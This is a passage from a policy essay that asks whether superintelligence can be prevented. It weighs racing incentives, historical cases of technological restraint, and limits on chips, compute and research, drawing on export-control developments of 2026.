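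In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader's belief about the rival doesn't affect which choice is better. If the leader thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, the average payoff is 3p from holding back and 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from racing. Racing is better by 1 at every value of p, so leaders will race whether or not they trust their rival.

The belief that superintelligence is inevitable can also affect whether there is a race to join. James O'Sullivan calls this "the manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. Investors put money into AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies they think are making the future, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own industry. Other approaches to AI then lack money and people. O'Sullivan thinks technology executives who say nobody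 can stop progress really mean that nobody can stop them.

This is close to Fisher and Severini's view that AGI could become inevitable because enough powerful competitors believe it is. Amodei accepts that the belief that doom is inevitable can be self-fulfilling, but he doesn't discuss whether the same might be true of his own belief that powerful AI is inevitable.

Belief is not enough by itself to produce human-level AI, though. O'Sullivan notes that researchers have been promising it within a couple of decades since at least the middle of the twentieth century. Those promises had little effect until chips were cheap enough and larger models kept getting better. O'Sullivan treats superintelligence as speculation that serves corporate interests, but a prediction may be right even if it benefits the executive who makes it, and the progress of 2026 has made that view much harder to maintain.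 His account of how the money and talent gathered does not depend on superintelligence being speculative.

### Warnings that drew people in

People who warned about superintelligence may also have hastened it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes how a superintelligent machine might escape human control and threaten humanity. Fisher and Severini list Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and Peter Thiel among those who endorsed the book. Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In 2015, Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI.

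In a May 2015 email that became public in a later lawsuit, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This reasoning is very close to the assurance game with a low p. Several OpenAI executives later left and founded Anthropic, which presented itself as the more safety-focused company. Both companies began with worries about dangerous AI, and they now compete at the frontier.

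In 2023, Altman also credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligence could destroy humanity, with doing more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman is not a neutral witness, since this account makes a prominent critic partly responsible for Altman's own company. Other people would probably have built large language models without Yudkowsky's warnings, though perhaps some years later.

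People who are warned about superintelligence hear that it would be very powerful as well as very dangerous. Those who conclude that nobody could control it will value winning little, as in the assurance game, but those who think only a careful developer could control it, and expect to be that developer, may value winning more than before. O'Sullivan describes each company justifying its speed by pointing to competitors who might be less careful. If every developer considers itself the careful one, a warning can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

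## Technologies that people refused, delayed or failed to stop

Despite competition, people have declined to build some technologies they could have built. Barnett and colleagues accept this but think those technologies were easy to refuse. They think prevention fails when a technology gives its adopters a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage that nothing else can provide.

If they are right, every technology that people have successfully refused offered an advantage that was slow to arrive, too small, or available another way. If everyone gave up a technology whose advantage was quick, large enough and unavailable any other way, that would prove them wrong.

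### Human cloning and gene editing

Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a team in Shanghai reported two cloned macaque monkeys in 2018, so the method would probably work in people. It would be very inefficient, since the Shanghai team placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two monkeys. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, and the United Nations' 2005 declaration is not binding. Even so, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. A company linked to a religious sect announced one in 2002 but never produced evidence.

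Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, which seems right. A government that cloned its best physicists would wait about twenty-five years for the clones to finish their studies, and the clones might not choose physics. So the refusal of cloning is little evidence of whether people could refuse a technology that gave them an advantage within a year.

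Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit, is almost as slow to pay off. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that countries barely pursue human genetic engineering, even though it would make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

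He Jiankui's experiment shows the limits of that restraint. The outcry and his prison sentence may have deterred others, but they came after the births. The restraint may also be weakening, because by late 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, including about $30 million for Preventive. Society can absorb three edited children, but if the first superintelligence escaped human control, punishing its developer would come too late.

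### Biological weapons and mirror life

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and a 1972 convention banned such weapons for every country that joined, as nearly all now have. But the convention provides for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its three official custodians, secretly expanded its own programme after signing. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

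Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, and they can infect the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, so it lost little by giving up biological ones. Its restraint therefore fits the view of Barnett and colleagues. The Soviet programme is more worrying for anyone who hopes to ban superintelligence, because a major power broke a treaty to develop a weapon of doubtful value, and its rivals could not prove the violation for more than a decade.

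Mirror life is an example of a technology refused before anyone could build it. Living things have proteins made of "left-handed" building blocks and DNA containing "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such organisms, warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They estimated that building one would take at least another decade, and recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

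As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a mirror bacterium. But the refusal to build one is only two years old, and it hasn't really been tested, because nobody could have built one in that time anyway. Refusing also meant giving up little, since mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, remain allowed, and no company was making money from mirror bacteria.

In 1974, biologists also called for a pre-emptive moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following year and let most of the work resume under safety rules. *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), a Guardian article by the journalist Garrison Lovely, lists this among the times when humanity restrained a valuable technology. The restraint was brief and a large biotechnology industry followed,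 so Asilomar is a precedent for pausing a technology to make it safer rather than for giving it up.

### Nuclear power and other resisted temptations

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. It calls them "resisted technological temptations". AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for the three cases that the group has investigated:

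| Technology | Value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests that became national movements, and political decisions after accidents |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Research ethics boards |

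Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its plants. Germany decided to phase out its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last in 2023. In the United States, regulation was the main obstacle. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of the three cases by Rick Korzekwa, estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a steady fraction. After that, companies built fewer plants and so learned less about building them cheaply, which made new plants even less attractive.

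Borretti concludes that societies can give up a valuable technology, but exaggerates in calling nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere". More than 400 reactors are running, France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them, and China is building more. Barnett and colleagues also make the good counterargument that countries without nuclear power can burn coal and gas or build dams. Resistance to nuclear power may weaken as demand for electricity grows. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident, so that its owner could restart it.

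Geoengineering is harder to explain. The usual proposal is to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts puts the cost at $1–10 billion a year, which many governments could afford. The benefits would be large, and nothing else would cool the planet as quickly. But the whole world would share those benefits, so a country that refuses does not fall behind one that goes ahead.

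Korzekwa thinks this kind of uncertainty about who gains is the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. Pfizer might not have earned much more by finishing its COVID-19 vaccine two months earlier, no matter how many lives that would have saved. AI developers, by contrast, can charge for what they make.

The cases show that social norms and cautious officials can hold back a technology despite strong incentives to develop it. Regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well, so they tend to refuse. An agency with the power to approve or reject large training runs might do the same. Norms among scientists can be fragile, though. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

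Grace infers that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. People neglected the drug rather than deciding not to develop it, but the case shows that a huge potential benefit may not be enough to get something built. The case is less relevant to superintelligence, because nobody is neglecting it.

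### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test of whether people can control technology, because no other technology is nearly as powerful. They point out that many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. But far fewer did than almost anyone had expected. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, by the nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud, counts nine today. Most studies from 1949 to 1964 had called further spread inevitable. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

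Robichaud describes how governments made the bomb harder to get and less worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that did without it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. After India tested a device in 1974, exporters agreed on a list of equipment that they would sell only under safeguards. Sanctions and the threat of force made cheating riskier, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. In time most governments came to believe that respectable countries do not seek nuclear weapons.

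Nuclear weapons technology still spread. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a smuggling network, and Iraq, Romania and North Korea all did secret nuclear work while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Design knowledge spread too. Nielsen recalls that remarks by an American weapons designer prompted at least two people to work out plausible home-made bomb designs. They lacked highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which the nuclear powers still control fairly well. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all.

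Sweden and Switzerland belonged to no alliance and still gave up their nuclear weapons programmes. So individual states can refuse a weapon that offers an overwhelming advantage, even when they could build it and have no formal guarantee of protection. A defender of Barnett and colleagues could say that an ally's protection was a substitute for having one's own bomb, but that explains West Germany and Japan better than Sweden and Switzerland.

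But limiting the spread of a weapon is much easier than making sure that nobody has it. If thirty states can build something and each has an independent 75% chance of refusing, on average seven or eight will build it. That would be a great success by the standards of 1963, but the chance that nobody builds it is 0.75^30, or about one in 5,600. Korzekwa similarly argues that two nuclear power plants are about twice as dangerous as one, but a single powerful AI system may endanger the whole world, so a policy that worked as well as nuclear regulation might still not be good enough.

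The result depends heavily on the number of possible builders. With only two, each 75% likely to refuse, the chance that neither builds it is 56%. Borretti argues that nuclear proliferation would once have been much easier to call inevitable than superintelligence is now, because Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb, while only the United States and China are in the race for superintelligence. This is a fair point as long as frontier AI stays so expensive. The two countries' choices are also not independent, and an agreement between them could make both refusals much more likely.

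### Printing, machinery and encryption

Barnett and colleagues also list three attempts at control that failed. Catholic monarchies tried to limit printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries through licences and censorship. In 1535 Francis I of France banned printing altogether, but he gave up within weeks. Protestant books continued to circulate and Protestantism kept growing.

Britain restricted the export of textile machinery from the eighteenth century until 1843, and for much of that time it also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 having memorised the designs, and was soon running a mill in Rhode Island. The rules may have slowed industrialisation in rival countries, but they did not stop it.

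In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for telephones to which the authorities would hold the keys. Barnett and colleagues say that the government prosecuted developers, but in the best-known case investigators spent three years on Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the program PGP, and never charged him. By then PGP had spread across the internet, and supporters had printed its source code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad. The government gave up on the Clipper Chip and in 2000 lifted most of the export rules.

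Each of these governments wanted to keep a technology while limiting what others did with it. Catholic kings had their own printers, Britain was full of cotton mills, and American agencies used strong encryption. Their failures are therefore better evidence that one country can't keep AI to itself than that an agreement among countries to do without it would fail. These governments were also trying to control things that were easy to carry or copy. Anyone can email a program, but a factory that makes advanced chips needs thousands of specialists and machines that very few companies can build.

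### Whether anybody had to build the atomic bomb

Some historians doubt that the atomic bomb was inevitable, although people often cite it as an example of a technology that was bound to arrive. The Guardian quotes Philip Zelikow, who led the 9/11 Commission, as saying that if the United States had not built one during the Second World War, it is not clear "when or possibly even if an atomic bomb ever is built".

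German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and scientists who had fled to the United States feared that Germany would use the discovery to make a bomb. Several countries did research, but only the United States went on to production during the war, spending about $2 billion. President Franklin Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941, and Germany decided against one in June 1942. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay by Haydn Belfield, treats the American rush to build a bomb as the result of a mistake. The historian James Hershberg says in *James Hershberg's Interview*, published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, that the country was "chasing a ghost". *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that officials would have rejected such an expensive project if they had expected it to be useless against Germany, because American strategy put the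 war in Europe first.

Countries that tried to build an atomic bomb could still fail. Ord (2022) sets out the scientific, engineering and political requirements and gives many examples of nations that did not meet them. Once the American project was under way, however, it continued even after its original purpose was gone. According to Nielsen, Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist who left when it became clear that Germany was not pursuing a bomb, and he knew that leaving would not change whether the Allies built one.

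Others think the bomb would have been built anyway. Richard Rhodes, who wrote the best-known history of the project, argues in *Richard Rhodes' Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) that the way scientific research works made it inevitable. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) argues from economics that if the cost of an advance falls exponentially, what was once impossible will eventually become inevitable. The project's managers paid extra for speed, and when they had several possible methods they pursued all of them at once. After the war, many countries could start a programme for much less.

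The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, had expected this to take about twenty years, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports other estimates ranging from two years to never. The Soviet success is weaker evidence for inevitability than it looks, because Soviet physicists had detailed information from spies inside the American project and knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

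Zelikow's argument is more convincing about when the bomb would be built than about whether it would be. Without the wartime project, it might well have come five or fifteen years later. But physicists everywhere knew about fission, reactors produce plutonium as they run, and the United States and the Soviet Union would probably still have become rivals. Without an agreement, the bomb would have stayed unbuilt only if governments had passed up a weapon that kept getting cheaper for decades. However, it got cheaper because governments and companies kept building reactors and enriching uranium, and a lasting agreement could have limited both.

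The Manhattan Project has become a model for AI policy. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* recounts that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. China does have an AI industry, whereas Germany had no bomb. But the Manhattan Project is also a warning that a country can keep racing long after its rival has dropped out.

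### What the lists leave out

Maas argues that people underestimate how often states have held back, because they forget the weapons that nobody built. Few people have heard of Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People also tend to assume that projects governments abandoned would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more analysis.

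Some of these cases are probably not examples of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. Cost helped to end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, so nobody had decided to delay the technology. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to untangle, and finds only "a few cases" in which states seem to have held back out of real concern about risks, treaties, their reputation or public pressure.

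A search for examples of restraint can mistake secret violations for successes. A list compiled in 1985 could have included the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, although it was still secretly developing them.

Restraint that has lasted so far may still fail. If there had been a 10% chance each year since Dolly's birth thirty years ago that somebody would clone a human, the chance of getting this far without a clone would be only about 4% (0.9^30), so the true rate is probably lower. But a rate of 2% a year is quite compatible with the record, since it would give a 55% chance of no clone so far, and it would also give an 87% chance of one within the next century. The record is even weaker evidence that restraint will last if human cloning became feasible only in about 2013, when scientists first obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. Even at 10%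 a year, the chance of thirteen years without a clone would be about one in four.

### How AI compares

| Technology | Military value | Visibility of the work | Cost of entry | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning and gene editing | Almost none for decades | Low | A well-equipped clinic | Ordinary fertility treatment |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Low | Moderate for a state | Other weapons |
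| Mirror life | Doubtful | Low | High for now | Ordinary biology |
| Nuclear power | Little | Very high | Billions of dollars a plant | Coal, gas, wind, sun |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Fairly high | High, but within reach of North Korea | An ally's protection, for some |
| Encryption | High | Almost none | A computer | Few |
| Superintelligence | Possibly decisive, if anyone can control it | High for the buildings, low for what happens in them | Hundreds of billions of dollars, but falling for any given capability | Narrower AI, for some purposes |

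Superintelligence is closest to nuclear weapons in military value. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that it will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". If that is right, and the owner can control the system, superintelligence meets every condition that Barnett and colleagues set. The table includes no unbuilt technology that clearly meets them all. But the great powers have never jointly tried to prevent such a technology before anyone had it. The first serious proposals for international control of atomic energy came after Hiroshima, when one country already had the bomb and another was working on it.

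If nobody can control a superintelligence, its builder gains no such advantage, and the situation resembles the assurance game. Grace argues that nobody has an economic incentive to build AI that would ruin its makers, just as nobody has one to build a machine that spreads caviar on roads, but accepts that people may build such AI by mistake.

Frontier AI also resembles a nuclear weapons programme more than encryption in its cost and visibility. Robichaud thinks computing power is the likely equivalent of enriched uranium, because AI needs a lot of it and the sites are large enough to find. Korzekwa cautions that inspectors can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, but may not be able to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. The comparison with uranium also weakens as algorithmic progress reduces the compute that a given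 capability requires, since a bomb still needs several kilograms of fissile material even with a better design.

The largest difference between AI and the technologies that states abandoned may be commercial. Maas notes that states have found it easier to abandon technologies that were far from completion and had no profitable uses along the way. A half-built bomb has no commercial value, whereas AI developers sell each new model and use the revenue to train the next. Some of the abandoned projects were also controlled by a single institution that could cancel them, but no institution has that control over AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, both limited only by money and physical constraints.

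Cloning and gene editing are therefore poor precedents, since people gave up so little by holding back. Nuclear power is a better precedent for using licensing to slow a profitable industry, though countries that gave it up had other sources of electricity. Nuclear weapons are the most useful precedent for controlling a scarce input, and the biological weapons convention shows why governments would need a way to check on each other. It is too late to object before an industry exists, as the mirror-life scientists did, but developers could still refuse steps they have not yet taken, such as letting AI design its successors without human involvement. The history of encryption is most relevant after a model is trained, because its parameters are a file that nobody can recall once it is on the internet.

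## Limiting the chips, money and research that superintelligence would need

Developers can refuse to work further towards superintelligence, and governments can make that work harder. Chalmers lists shortages among the circumstances that might prevent superintelligence, and a government can create a shortage on purpose. Training a frontier model requires chips, electricity, money, skilled staff and knowledge of the methods. Restricting any of these lowers the chance that someone builds superintelligence in a given year, even if the restriction only raises the price or causes delays, because fewer projects start and those that do take longer.

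An input is easiest to restrict if it has few suppliers, is hard to hide and costs a lot to produce. But a restriction may stop working, even if nobody breaks it, when something else can replace the input. Better methods reduce the need for chips, and AI systems can do some of the work of researchers.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Chips are the easiest input to restrict. As Aguirre notes, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the vast majority of AI chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design them. A handful of governments could therefore cut off the supply. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld the licence that ASML needed to sell its most advanced machines to China.

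A limit on chipmaking machines works slowly, because factories go on using the ones they have. A limit on new chips would work faster, because most AI chips are recent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70% of it is less than a year old at any time. With 2.5-fold growth, the share would be 60%. A year without new chips would therefore leave developers with 30 to 40% of the computing power they would otherwise have had.

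Aguirre also proposes controls inside the chips, like those that let people lock a stolen phone. A chip could do a set amount of work and then stop until a regulator authorised more. It could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. A regulator could check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres. Aguirre thinks today's AI chips already have the hardware for a first version. But a government with the chips in its own buildings could try to remove the controls.

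### Electricity, money and liability

Control over data centres and electricity is much less concentrated, divided among cloud companies, electricity suppliers and local planners in dozens of countries. A planner can refuse a building permit or a grid connection, but the developer can build elsewhere or install its own gas turbines. The developer can also divide the work among smaller sites, so an American export rule of November 2026 counts together data centres that share work over a network, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

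Frontier developers get most of their money from investors rather than revenue, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A credible law against selling a superintelligence would lower the profits investors hope for, so it could reduce funding before anyone had to enforce it. But it would do little to discourage a government that wanted the system for its armed forces, and developers could still fund some research by selling permitted products.

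Aguirre's plan for strict liability would put pressure on other companies too. He wants liability to be "joint and several", so a victim could claim the full amount from any company responsible for a system. A cloud company might then refuse to host a dangerous model. He would also make executives personally liable, in some cases under criminal law, and let judges order a developer to stop.

### Researchers and what they publish

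Skilled staff are scarce, but governments have few good ways to restrict them. A government can refuse visas or forbid certain work, but Britain's ban on emigration did not stop Samuel Slater from leaving. The shortage is also easing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Researchers could have more effect than a visa rule by refusing to take part, as Bengio asked his former students to do, but that effect would shrink as AI takes over their work.

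Published research is the hardest input to restrict, because people can copy it for free. Frontier developers already keep many of their methods secret. However, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that most Chinese developers publish their models' code and parameters. Such models are called open-weight, because parameters are also known as weights. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models.

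In January 2025 the American government introduced export controls on the parameters of some models. It announced in May that it would not enforce them, and Morrison Foerster reports that it formally withdrew them in November 2026. Secrecy can also attract attention. In 1940 American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

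| Input | Who controls it | Concentration | How people could get round a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | ASML and the Dutch and American governments | One company for the most advanced | Spend years developing a rival machine |
| AI chips | TSMC, Nvidia and a few others | Very high | Smuggle chips, or rent them abroad |
| Data centres and power | Cloud companies, electricity suppliers, planners | Low | Build elsewhere, or on several small sites |
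| Money | Investors and governments | Moderate | Use state funds or sales of permitted products |
| Skilled staff | The staff and their employers | High, but falling | Train more people, or use AI |
| Research | Developers and universities | Low once published | Copy it |

### The argument from concentration

Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier and asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" No government could prevent superintelligence if a lone genius could build it on a laptop, but a government could regulate two companies, which Borretti thinks have little political power to resist.

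Open-weight models are a good test of this argument, because anyone can keep using them after the company that made them has closed. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that analysts thought Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, could narrow the gap between China and the United States to weeks. But *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind by its measure on 3 December.

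Other measures show a larger gap. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a gap of six to seven months on computer security tasks. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Public tests probably understate the gap, since developers can train their models on similar questions.

If the American government closed Borretti's two companies, other developers would already have models about as good as the closed companies' models had been three to ten months earlier. Their models would probably improve more slowly than they do now. Many of these developers use distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one, and they would lose the best models to distill from. They also have far fewer chips than the two companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026)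 reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined.

The small number of leading companies is therefore a weak reason to think that superintelligence is preventable, because others could take their place. The concentration of chip-making is a better reason, because those other companies depend on the same few chip-makers. But Borretti underestimates the industry's political power. The January 2025 rule that covered model parameters would also have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and the government abandoned it after protests from industry and allied countries.

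### What American export controls have achieved

The United States' restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, in place since October 2022, are the largest test so far of limiting an input to AI. The controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from renting them in other countries. BIS (2026) presented the November 2026 rule as a way to close this gap.

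The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days. The rule also requires licences for many sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on.

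There are early signs that restrictions slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of a model with about three trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release to early 2027 or later.

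The controls have also led to evasion and invention:

- **Diversion.** American authorities have been investigating foreign companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China since 2024, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).
- **Distillation.** Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of American models.
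- **Efficiency.** In November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that, according to the company, performs as well as models with two to three trillion.
- **Domestic chips.** China has spent heavily on its own chip industry, and Huawei sells AI chips that a Chinese factory makes with older machines.

After four years of controls, Chinese developers are still only months behind. That suggests a country can't use chip controls to keep a long lead while its own companies sell access to their best models. It is weaker evidence about whether controls could prevent superintelligence, because the American government has been trying to stay ahead, not to reduce the total amount of computing. The controls may even make computing cheaper for the developers closest to superintelligence. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese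 ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7% within a month.

A limit that applied to everyone would remove some of the ways around it. If no one trained a more capable model, followers would have no better model to learn from. But the limit would also have to cover American companies, which the present controls protect from competition.

### A cap on training compute

Aguirre proposes such a limit. Developers would report any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that ran at more than 10^18 FLOP a second. Nobody could exceed 10^27 FLOP for training or 10^20 FLOP a second for operation, which is about the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The plan limits operating speed because a system may also become dangerous by thinking very fast. When Aguirre published it in March 2025, nobody had used 10^27 FLOP to train a model. Training compute had been growing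 four- to fivefold a year, so developers have probably passed that figure since.

Algorithmic progress is the main difficulty for any cap. Suppose that governments set one at 10^24 FLOP, about three times what GPT-3 took, and that a superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP with present methods. Nobody knows the real figure. Methods would then have to become 10,000 times more efficient before anyone could build a superintelligence under the cap. If they improve by a constant factor each year,

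years until the cap fails = log(10,000) / log(yearly factor).

| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until the cap fails | Extra years if the cap is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 | 1 |
| 3 times | 8 | 2 |
| 1.5 times | 23 | 6 |
| 1.1 times | 97 | 24 |

The first three rates are within the range of published estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of 3 times a year for pretraining and estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for all of training. Another study found 1.5 times a year for pretraining small models and 2.5 times for large ones. The rate of 1.1 is hypothetical. Depending on the rate, the same cap might last less than eight years or most of a century.

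Governments could keep lowering the cap as methods improve. But if methods became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to about 10^20 FLOP in a little over eight years. A single modern chip can do that much computation in three days, so inspectors would have to watch individual chips instead of large data centres. Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and sees them as a way to gain time. He writes that a limit would not be useful for very long if the compute needed for the most capable AI fell as fast as it did for image recognition, by a factor of 2.5 each year for a given performance.

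### Whether better methods need more compute

A cap would last longer if algorithmic progress depended on growing compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They treated most of this gain as equal for large and small models, and found little sign that new methods helped larger models more.

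Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced one improvement at a time in a small modern transformer with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in small models. Adding other studies' estimates for improvements they had not tested raised this to about 76, far short of 22,000.

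They then trained recurrent networks and transformers of different sizes. At a modest level of accuracy, the recurrent network needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a higher level it needed 29 times as much. If that trend continued up to the computing budgets of 2023, the switch to transformers would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and data would have cut it by a further factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements combined by only about 2.6. Together these make a factor of 3,360, most of which comes from methods whose benefit depends on scale.

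On this account, much of what looked like steady progress in methods came from growth in compute, which made a few good ideas increasingly valuable. If compute stopped growing, only the other improvements would continue. A factor of 2.6 over eleven years is about 9% a year, close to the bottom row of the table. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Under such limits, researchers might also miss good ideas that look unimpressive in small experiments.

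But a cap would not stop someone from inventing another method as good as the transformer. If such a method cut the compute needed by a factor of 350 under the 10^24 FLOP cap, it would close more than half of the gap to 10^28 on a logarithmic scale. With other efficiency gains of 10% a year, the cap would then fail after about 35 years instead of 97. The cap is also about 77 times the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues used, so researchers could still find many methods that work well only at scale.

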